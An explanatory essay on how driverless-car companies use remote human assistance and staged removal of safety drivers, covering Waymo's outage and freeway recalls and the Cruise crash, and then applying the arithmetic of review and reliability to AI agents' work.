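Waymo has too few remote agents to watch every car continuously. In February 2026, it had about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Parked cars need little help, so the number of moving cars per agent is a better measure. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If those cars averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at any time, or 23 per agent. Even if every agent were always busy, a moving car could have a person's attention for only about 4% of the time on average. The true share must be lower, because some agents handle collisions and talk to the police.

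The same figures are also consistent with very frequent, short requests. If each took ten seconds, 70 agents could answer about one for every mile the fleet drives. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how many requests agents answer per thousand miles and how many of those answers change what the car does.

### Has the person only moved out of sight?

In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy called the empty driver's seat a little deceptive. He said companies had moved the person somewhere passengers can't see rather than really removing them, though he admitted he didn't know the full extent of this. The companies reply that the ADS does all the driving and the staff only advise it.

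Waymo's staffing figures support the companies' claim that remote staff don't constantly supervise the cars. A safety driver watches one car all the time, and 70 remote staff can't do that for 1,600 cars. Nobody is waiting at a desk to brake for a child, so remote drivers can't be the reason for Waymo's low crash rate.

Karpathy has a stronger case on judgment. If an ADS can't determine whether it may pass a bus and a person decides for it, that person has made the important decision, even if the ADS does the steering. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying even one input can make somebody a driver. On his reading of SAE's definitions, a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. This seems a stretch, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road and take over immediately, and Waymo's agents can't do either. The newsletter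 Changing Lanes compares the staff to air traffic controllers, but controllers monitor their aircraft, and Waymo insists that its agents don't monitor cars.

Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if remote staff don't reply, for example by pulling off the freeway, and Zoox makes a similar claim. If that works, the vehicles don't need remote staff to avoid crashes, but they still need help to keep moving. The importance of that help became clear in San Francisco when hundreds of Waymos couldn't get it promptly on the same evening.

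### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the ADS sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During the outage, cars that sent these requests waited for an answer.

Waymo (2026) described the outage in a filing to California's utilities commission. It detected the first dark signals around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park or recall the cars. A company spokesperson, quoted by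 LightSource, said the outage had also damaged local connectivity and delayed some confirmations.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars must have stopped more than once, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, and Waymo told KQED of 62 retrievals. The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

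According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymos blocked public transit vehicles. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because suspending service doesn't clear the cars already stuck.

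During power outages in San Francisco, the city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 p.m. that came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* recounts that Mayor Lurie resorted to texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The city says emergency crews moved at least four Waymos themselves, but Waymo knows of only two.

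### Why average staffing failed

A center that staffs for average demand relies on cars needing help at different times. Suppose it has 70 agents who can each handle two requests a minute, so the center can handle 140, and the fleet normally sends 70 a minute. If the requests are independent, the number typically varies by about √70, or eight, in either direction, so demand will practically never reach 140.

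Now suppose a power cut makes 400 cars each send an extra request every two minutes. Demand jumps to 270 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 130 a minute. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 70 agents.) Waymo would need almost twice as many agents to keep up, and most of the extra agents would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Congestion can make the surge worse. A car waiting at a junction slows the traffic behind it, which creates more confusing scenes and more requests. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. That is difficult when they handle each request separately. The outage also strained the other means of recovery, because the hotline and roadside crews were busy with the same stopped cars.

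Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars make. It can now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told city supervisors in March that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now also triggers an internal alert. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but didn't give the supervisors a number.

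Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. Dropping them removes the queue, but it also removes a check on the ADS. The loss of protection depends on how often staff used to answer "no". The change also addresses only one cause of a surge. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block streets with rubble and cut phone service at the same time, and a blackout notice would not show which streets were passable. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

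Remote help can also fail for a single car. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got into the Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### When the answer is wrong

Every company assured Markey that its ADS would reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of the January case in Austin, where an agent wrongly answered that a school bus's signals were off and the Waymo drove past it. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake. In its report, his office asks whether the agent had an American driver's license, since about half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines and need only a local one.

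The assurance is less believable on the questions where the ADS most needs help, because it is least able to catch human errors there. If a person suggests a path through a cyclist, the ADS can detect the cyclist and refuse. But it asked about the bus because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such errors are. Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Waymo says it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. In 2025 the German testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program against an industry guideline and found that Waymo followed it. An audit of training and procedures is useful, but it doesn't measure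 how often agents make mistakes.

### Rules for remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Zoox is a partial exception because the federal exemption that allows its unusual vehicles on the road sets training and reporting requirements for remote staff. In March 2026, Markey said he would introduce a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

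California has gone further by setting training requirements for remote staff. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, also gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. Such a line would have spared the dispatcher the 53-minute wait in December, but it might not have freed the ambulance. The city had already asked Waymo to move that car at 5:28 p.m., and 27 minutes later it was still asking when a field crew would arrive.

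San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants companies to disclose where their cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the utilities commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

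## How is the human taken out in stages, and when is the human put back?

San Francisco wants emergency plans to grow with the fleet because companies add driverless cars gradually. They also remove the human gradually, usually in this order:

| Stage | Who can prevent a crash within seconds | Who newly faces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | the ADS and a safety driver | staff |
| Public roads with a safety driver | the ADS and a safety driver | other road users |
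| Driverless, with nobody aboard | the ADS alone | other road users, without the safety driver's protection |
| Driverless, with employees riding | the ADS alone | employees |
| Driverless, with public riders in a small area | the ADS alone | passengers |
| More roads, hours and weather, and higher speeds | the ADS alone | everyone in the new conditions |

The biggest step is removing the safety driver, because nobody can then correct the ADS within a second or two. Adding passengers later doesn't make a crash much more likely, but more people could be hurt if one happens. Employees ride before the public partly because they know more about the risk and can tell engineers when the car does something odd. In California, Uber, Nuro and Lucid now have empty cars on the road, and employees are due to ride next.

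Some companies, including Motional and Tesla, changed the order by carrying paying passengers while a person was still in the car to intervene. This let them practice pick-ups and drop-offs early, but the safety record from those rides covered only supervised driving.

A company repeats some of the stages whenever it widens the operating domain. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes Waymo's expansions as closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there.

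### What a company checks before each step

A good record at one stage can't by itself justify the next, because the next stage removes a protection or adds a condition that the record doesn't cover. Companies use a safety case to supply the rest of the justification. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, describes what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain.

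The company starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a freeway service, the main claim might be that the cars are safe enough to carry passengers at 65 miles an hour in Phoenix. A smaller claim might be that they stay out of closed lanes. The evidence for that could include results from thousands of simulated closures and a few dozen staged on a test track, along with a count of real closures that cars with safety drivers had handled correctly.

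UL 4600 lists many hazards, and the company must either address each one or justify leaving it out. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a failure rate or a number of test miles. It calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the claim that cars stay out of closed lanes, the indicator might be the number of entries per thousand closures. The company would have to keep measuring it after launch, so the safety case is never finished.

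The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed dangers that the case should have exposed. An independent assessor helps, but only if they look for hazards the company missed as well as checking the ones it listed.

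*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo assesses safety before releasing new software. Waymo evaluates the hardware, driving behavior and fleet operations separately. To evaluate behavior, engineers test the software on a library of dangerous situations. They also replay drives recorded in the area where the cars will operate, to estimate how often the software would crash and how badly. Senior staff then weigh the remaining risk and decide whether to release the software. Waymo does not publish the full evidence behind each decision, so outsiders can judge whether the process is sensible but not whether a particular release should have passed.

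### What a small fleet protects against

A company that starts small limits the damage if its decision was wrong. Suppose an ADS is secretly ten times as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, so it has an injury crash about every 26,500 miles. Each car drives 100 miles a day. The company becomes convinced that something is wrong after five injury crashes, and then takes a week to investigate and stop the fleet. If r is the crash rate per mile, n the number of cars, d the miles each drives in a day and L the delay in days, the expected number of crashes during the delay is

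r × n × d × L

| Cars | Days until the fifth crash | Crashes in the following week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 133 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 100 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 26 | 31 |
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 106 | 111 |

The first five crashes happen regardless of fleet size. The larger fleets do more harm because they keep driving while people decide what to do, so a company that can stop its cars within an hour can safely start with more of them. Starting with 10 cars instead of 100 prevents only two or three crashes here and delays discovery of the problem by four months.

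Keeping the fleet small also leads to more injury crashes if the car is safer than human drivers. Suppose its injury-crash rate equals Waymo's, and the company runs 100 cars for a year when it could have run 1,000. If people drive the 33 million miles that the other 900 cars would have driven, they will have about 100 more injury crashes than the robotaxis would have had. Two weeks at 100 cars would lead to only about four more. On these numbers, a short trial with a small fleet is well worth it, but a year-long one is hard to defend unless there is serious doubt about the car.

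The calculation works for injury crashes because they happen often enough to reveal a problem quickly. In a year, 100 cars cover 3.65 million miles, over which human drivers would average less than one crash with a serious injury or a death. A fleet that small can't show in a year whether an ADS is somewhat worse than people at avoiding these crashes. It also takes longer than a larger fleet to encounter rare situations.

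At some point, then, the company has to expand without knowing the true failure rate. The 3/M rule is one way to decide how many miles to add. After M miles without a failure, another m miles will probably bring no more than 3m/M failures on average. A company that doubles its total mileage at each stage therefore accepts an average of up to three failures per stage. A company that wants to accept no more than one can increase its total by only a third. If both start from 30,000 miles and review the record once a month before expanding, the first would reach 30 million miles in ten months and the second in two years.

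### How Tesla and Motional removed the person

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with invited riders and a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In January 2026 it began running a few cars without a monitor alongside the monitored ones. By late July its robotaxis had covered 380,000 miles unsupervised, and by 25 November it had 1,556 vehicles on the Texas register.

That was rapid growth relative to the evidence Tesla had published. If all the registered cars had been in service and driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered another 380,000 miles in two and a half days. But Tesla also has unpublished data from its monitored robotaxis and its customers' cars, which it could reasonably use to find faults, though these data are weaker evidence about how the cars drive when nobody can step in. The federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after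 the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Tesla's robotaxis still have safety drivers in California, where the company would need further permits to remove them. Tesla can leave the driver's seat empty in Austin because Texas has different laws, not necessarily because the cars drive better there.

Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with safety drivers in March 2026 and removed the drivers on 2 December. Motional and the company it grew out of had already given supervised rides in the city for years before Motional paused its service in 2024 to rework the technology. Motional's first driverless service covered only a small part of the city.

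Neither company has published all the evidence behind its decision to take the person out. The number of months spent at a stage is a poor substitute for that evidence, because a company could spend a year repeating easy trips or a month testing hard ones.

### Permits in California and Texas

California requires separate permission for each stage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for driverless testing, and a third for deployment, meaning public use of the cars. The utilities commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

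Under rules the DMV updated in April 2026, a maker of passenger cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before deployment. It must also submit a safety case. The mileage requirement can only screen out companies that are clearly unprepared, so approval rests mostly on the safety case. By the 3/M rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that a car has fewer than 60 such crashes per million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate in Waymo's benchmark.

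The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, or how many it operates, without suspending the whole service. Police can report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV, even though there is no driver to ticket.

Texas has lighter rules. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars on its roads without a special permit and stopped cities from making their own rules. The state introduced an authorization requirement in May 2026, four months after Tesla began removing its monitors. A company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the ADS fails. It doesn't need separate testing permits or a minimum number of miles. Texas can suspend or restrict an authorization if the cars endanger the public, but before the cars start operating, it relies much more on the company's word.

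NHTSA has authority over vehicle defects in both states. It doesn't approve an ADS in advance, but it can investigate one and press for a recall. A recall of driverless cars is often a software update that the company installs on its own fleet, so a recalled robotaxi may never be taken out of service.

Crash records don't yet show which state's approach is safer, because the companies, roads and miles driven differ too much. California's permit steps take more time and give officials more chances to say no, but they didn't prevent the problems Waymo's cars had on freeways, where the company had every permit it needed.

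### Waymo's first freeway pauses

Freeways have no pedestrians crossing at junctions and few sharp turns, but a car has to recognize hazards from much farther away. At 65 miles an hour it covers 95 feet every second and carries nearly seven times as much energy into a collision as it would at 25. Waymo therefore added freeways late, opening them to public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Jacobs reports in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that early-access users went first and that the company had worked out freeway protocols with police and state safety agencies.

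The first known problem came in Phoenix five months later. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA lists one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee, which reviews events on the road, restricted freeway driving until Waymo improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

That did not solve the problem. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that a Waymo he was riding in that month sped up in a construction zone while police pursued it. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighborhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis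 after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information, and a week later it decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles then capable of driverless freeway travel. Between 16 and 29 June they received software meant to recognize construction zones better, prioritize them over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that entered a zone anyway, giving people a larger role in recovering from the error.

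Waymo also returned to freeways gradually. Its cars began driving on them again on 25 June but carried no public riders there for another month. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with the other cities to follow, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected Bay Area freeway rides within days. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September.

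### The second failure

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymos had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to the company's next recall filing, cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video that shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

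Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. Two days later the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to ban driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo took corrective action. To regain access, the company must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

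Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets on the same day, although California's order doesn't apply in Arizona, Texas or Florida. The public didn't learn of either decision until 17 November. A spokesperson said freeway testing would continue with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo has therefore put safety drivers back on the freeway a year after it began carrying passengers there without them.

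On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had already finished updating the cars for hand signals on 6 November. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and by early December there was no news that the state had lifted its restriction.

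The two freeway recall filings list 24 times that Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes or construction zones over seven months, and Waymo had suspended freeway rides for more than two of those months. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but there were too many to treat as "largely isolated incidents", as a spokesperson described them.

Waymo also reacted more slowly the second time. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered the Bay Area closure, but in November it waited six days after the Burlingame incident. If it had stopped on 6 November, it would have avoided the three incidents on the 9th. The time between an incident and the company's response is the delay L in the exposure formula, and a company can shorten it without improving the ADS.

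### What the repeat failure says about validating a fix

The June software may not have fixed the fault it targeted, or the October incidents may have had a different cause. Waymo describes the incidents only as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Engineers need to know the cause to fix it, but a car in a closed lane can endanger road workers whatever the cause. A company that tests a fix only against the causes it has found can pass every test while its cars still enter construction zones for other reasons.

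The fix probably also appeared to work for a while. If the 11 incidents in October and November came from only four closures, and there were none in the nine weeks after public rides resumed, the chance of such a quiet start at a constant rate would have been about one in 500, so the rate probably rose. Waymo was bringing freeway service back city by city, which exposed its cars to more closures. Road crews may also have used different layouts, or a later software release may have changed how the cars behaved. In any of these cases, the quiet weeks gave too favorable an impression.

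Even when a fix reduces errors, a test with no errors doesn't mean they are gone. Suppose a fix cuts the rate at which cars wrongly enter closures from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If Waymo tests the new software at 500 closures, it has a 61% chance of seeing no errors. With the old software, the chance would have been less than 1%, so a clean result is good evidence that the fix helped. But if the fleet then meets 5,000 closures in normal service, it will wrongly enter about five of them.

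To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need them to handle 30,000 different closures without an error. Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame, which suggests that when one car gets a layout wrong, the next will too. So 1,000 correct passes through a single set of cones would show little about how the software handles other closures.

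No company will find 30,000 different freeway closures quickly, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation and closed courses. Waymo used both before the July return, and its cars still failed, so the DMV has good reason to ask for more. Waymo could report how many closures its cars passed in freeway tests with safety drivers, how often those drivers had to intervene, and how many different layouts the tests covered. A limited return at night, when road crews do much of their work, could test the fix faster than months of daytime driving, but it would put more workers at risk if the fix didn't work.

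### Why only the freeways closed

Neither Waymo nor the DMV stopped the cars on city streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo responded to criticism of its freeway driving by citing its 82% reduction in injury crashes. Because that comparison excludes freeways, it is almost no evidence about whether the cars are safe near freeway road crews, though it is strong evidence for keeping the street service open.

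Closing everything would also have had a downside. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 12 more injury crashes a week than Waymo's cars over the roughly 4 million miles the fleet drove each week in February. The difference may be smaller, since some passengers would take a train or stay at home, and the benchmark may be too high.

A practical reason is that a freeway is easy to recognize on a map. Waymo couldn't just program its cars to avoid closed lanes, because they didn't always detect that a lane was closed. It had to withdraw them from a larger area with a boundary they could follow reliably, as it had done after the San Antonio flood.

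The boundary between freeways and city streets doesn't fit the problem perfectly, because city streets also have construction zones and officers directing traffic, and the second November recall concerned junctions, not freeways. The cars have more time to correct a mistake at lower speeds, but they still have the same weakness.

The freeway restriction will also make some trips slower and more expensive than with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Longer city routes expose the cars to more junctions and pedestrians, although Waymo's record is much better documented on city streets than on freeways.

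### Cruise, where the whole service ended

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started a maneuver meant to clear the road after a minor crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet toward the curb at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

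The first impact may have been hard for any driver to avoid. The dragging was a serious driving failure, because the car moved off without locating the person it had just hit. An attentive human driver would almost certainly have got out to look. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how the software behaved after a collision, so this failure, like Waymo's, led to a specific fix.

The company's other failure was not being candid with regulators. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but when they met regulators that day, they tried to play the full video and did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that investigated for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude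 that staff had set out to hide the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

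Waymo lost access to freeways after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, while Cruise lost its whole driverless service in California after a single crash. The severity of the injury in the Cruise crash explains part of the difference, and the DMV has since gained clearer powers to impose partial limits. But to restrict only the dangerous part of a service, a regulator has to trust the company's account of which part is dangerous. The DMV has not publicly accused Waymo of withholding information about the freeway incidents. After October 2023, Cruise could not have fixed its problem with a software update, because the DMV could no longer rely on its reports in the same way.

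Cruise later put people back behind the wheel and resumed limited testing in Arizona and Texas, but its robotaxis never returned to public service. General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash and the withheld information were not the only reasons the program ended.

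## What does this imply for other work done by AI?

A company that uses AI to write software or answer customers has to weigh costs as General Motors did with Cruise, but on a smaller scale. It must decide, for each kind of task, whether to pay someone to check the AI's work.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Review pays when

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of the review

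The error rate is the share of tasks the AI gets wrong, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Suppose the AI makes one error in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer catches 80% of them. If an error costs $500, review is worth

0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40 per task

If an error costs $50,000, review is worth $40 per task. At a wage of $60 an hour, that buys 40 minutes of a reviewer's time, while 40 cents buys 24 seconds. A draft reply to a customer may therefore deserve only a glance, while a change to the payroll system deserves a careful reading.

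Each nine the AI gains cuts the value of review to a tenth. The table keeps the catch rate at 80%.

| AI errors | Value of review if an error costs $500 | $50,000 | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4 | $400 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.40 | $40 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.0004 | $0.04 | $4 |

The bottom row is probably too generous, because reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare.

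The same arithmetic shows why a company with a good ADS wants to remove the safety driver. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, supervision costs $2 a mile. If safety drivers prevented half of the injury crashes that Waymo's driverless cars now have, they would prevent one every 3 million miles. The company would spend about $6 million in wages for each crash prevented, and few injury crashes cost that much.

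The rule is least reliable when an error can't be undone. If an agent puts a bug into a program, a programmer can restore the earlier version, but nobody can restore a customer database after the agent deletes the only copy. A company can average its losses over thousands of small errors, but not if a single error puts it out of business.

A company applying the rule may also count only its own costs. If a bug exposes a million people's Social Security numbers, those people bear most of the harm, so the company will review too little unless the law makes it pay.

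Correlated errors are another problem. An average of one error in 1,000 tasks could mean one error a day for years, or hundreds in one afternoon after a faulty update. Reviewers who can handle one error a day can't handle hundreds at once, just as Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up during the San Francisco power outage.

A company can only count the errors that somebody notices. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and the company believes they catch everything, it will underestimate the error rate by a fifth. The missed errors may do more damage as other people build on the work that contains them.

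Error rates can be much quicker to measure in other work than in driving. By the 3/M rule, if an AI completes 3,000 tasks without an error, we can be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one error per 1,000 tasks. A busy customer-service system could handle that many in a day. But somebody has to check all 3,000 carefully enough to catch any error, and showing six nines takes 3 million such checks.

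### Errors that build up over many steps

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running code. If every step has to succeed and each has the same independent chance p of succeeding, an agent completes n steps with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To complete the whole task with six-nines reliability, it needs eight nines on every step.

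Agents do better than this when they notice and fix their own mistakes. If an agent fixes nine of every ten errors, its per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes the task about 90% of the time.

Automatic tests can do the same job. If the 100 steps are divided into ten blocks, with a test after each one, the agent can repeat any block that fails. At 99% reliability per step, a block succeeds 90% of the time, so the repeats add about 11% to the work. With a perfect test, the agent would eventually complete every task. Even if the test misses one bad block in ten, the agent's success rate on the whole task rises from 37% to 90%.

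Programmers can often write such tests and run them for almost nothing. But a robotaxi can't undo a collision. Some office work is more like driving, because an agent can't take back a payment or an email after sending it.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a research organization, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives an agent more than 100 software tasks, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

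In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at about three hours. This gap is normal. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a required success rate p, the horizon is

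T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For a 16-hour half-life, this gives about five hours at 80% and under a tenth of a second at six nines.

The table also shows what happens if the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, which became Ord's preferred model in 2026. It uses a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival, with a shape of 0.6. (A shape of 1 gives a constant risk, and lower values give a risk that falls with time.)

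| Required success rate | Task length with constant risk | Task length with falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |
| 99.9999% | 0.08 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The bottom row is far outside the data, since no software task takes a person a tenth of a second. But it does show that a system can have a long 50% horizon and still be very unreliable by the standards of driving.

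METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a mistake in its setup, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. METR runs about 1,000 attempts per model, six for each task. By the 3/M rule, 1,000 attempts without a failure would show only about two and a half nines, and less than that if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

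Under Ord's constant-risk model, an agent gains a nine on tasks of a fixed length each time its half-life becomes ten times longer, which takes 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found, each nine takes almost two years, close to the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy recalled from Tesla. If they double every four months, each nine would take 13 months, and an agent now at 50% on 16-hour tasks would reach six nines on them in about six and a half years. Nobody knows whether horizons will keep doubling that fast, or whether reliability will improve along with them.

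### Does an agent fail at random, or on the same tasks?

Ord gave up the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters below 1 for every AI model, which means the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The values were mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for human workers. If the Weibull curves are right, agents do worse on short tasks than their 50% horizon suggests, and better on very long ones. But the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

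The falling risk may not be real either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant. Agents fail most of the hard tasks at fairly short lengths, so the successes at longer lengths come mainly from easy ones. Failures per hour then seem to fall, although no task gets easier as the agent works on it. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

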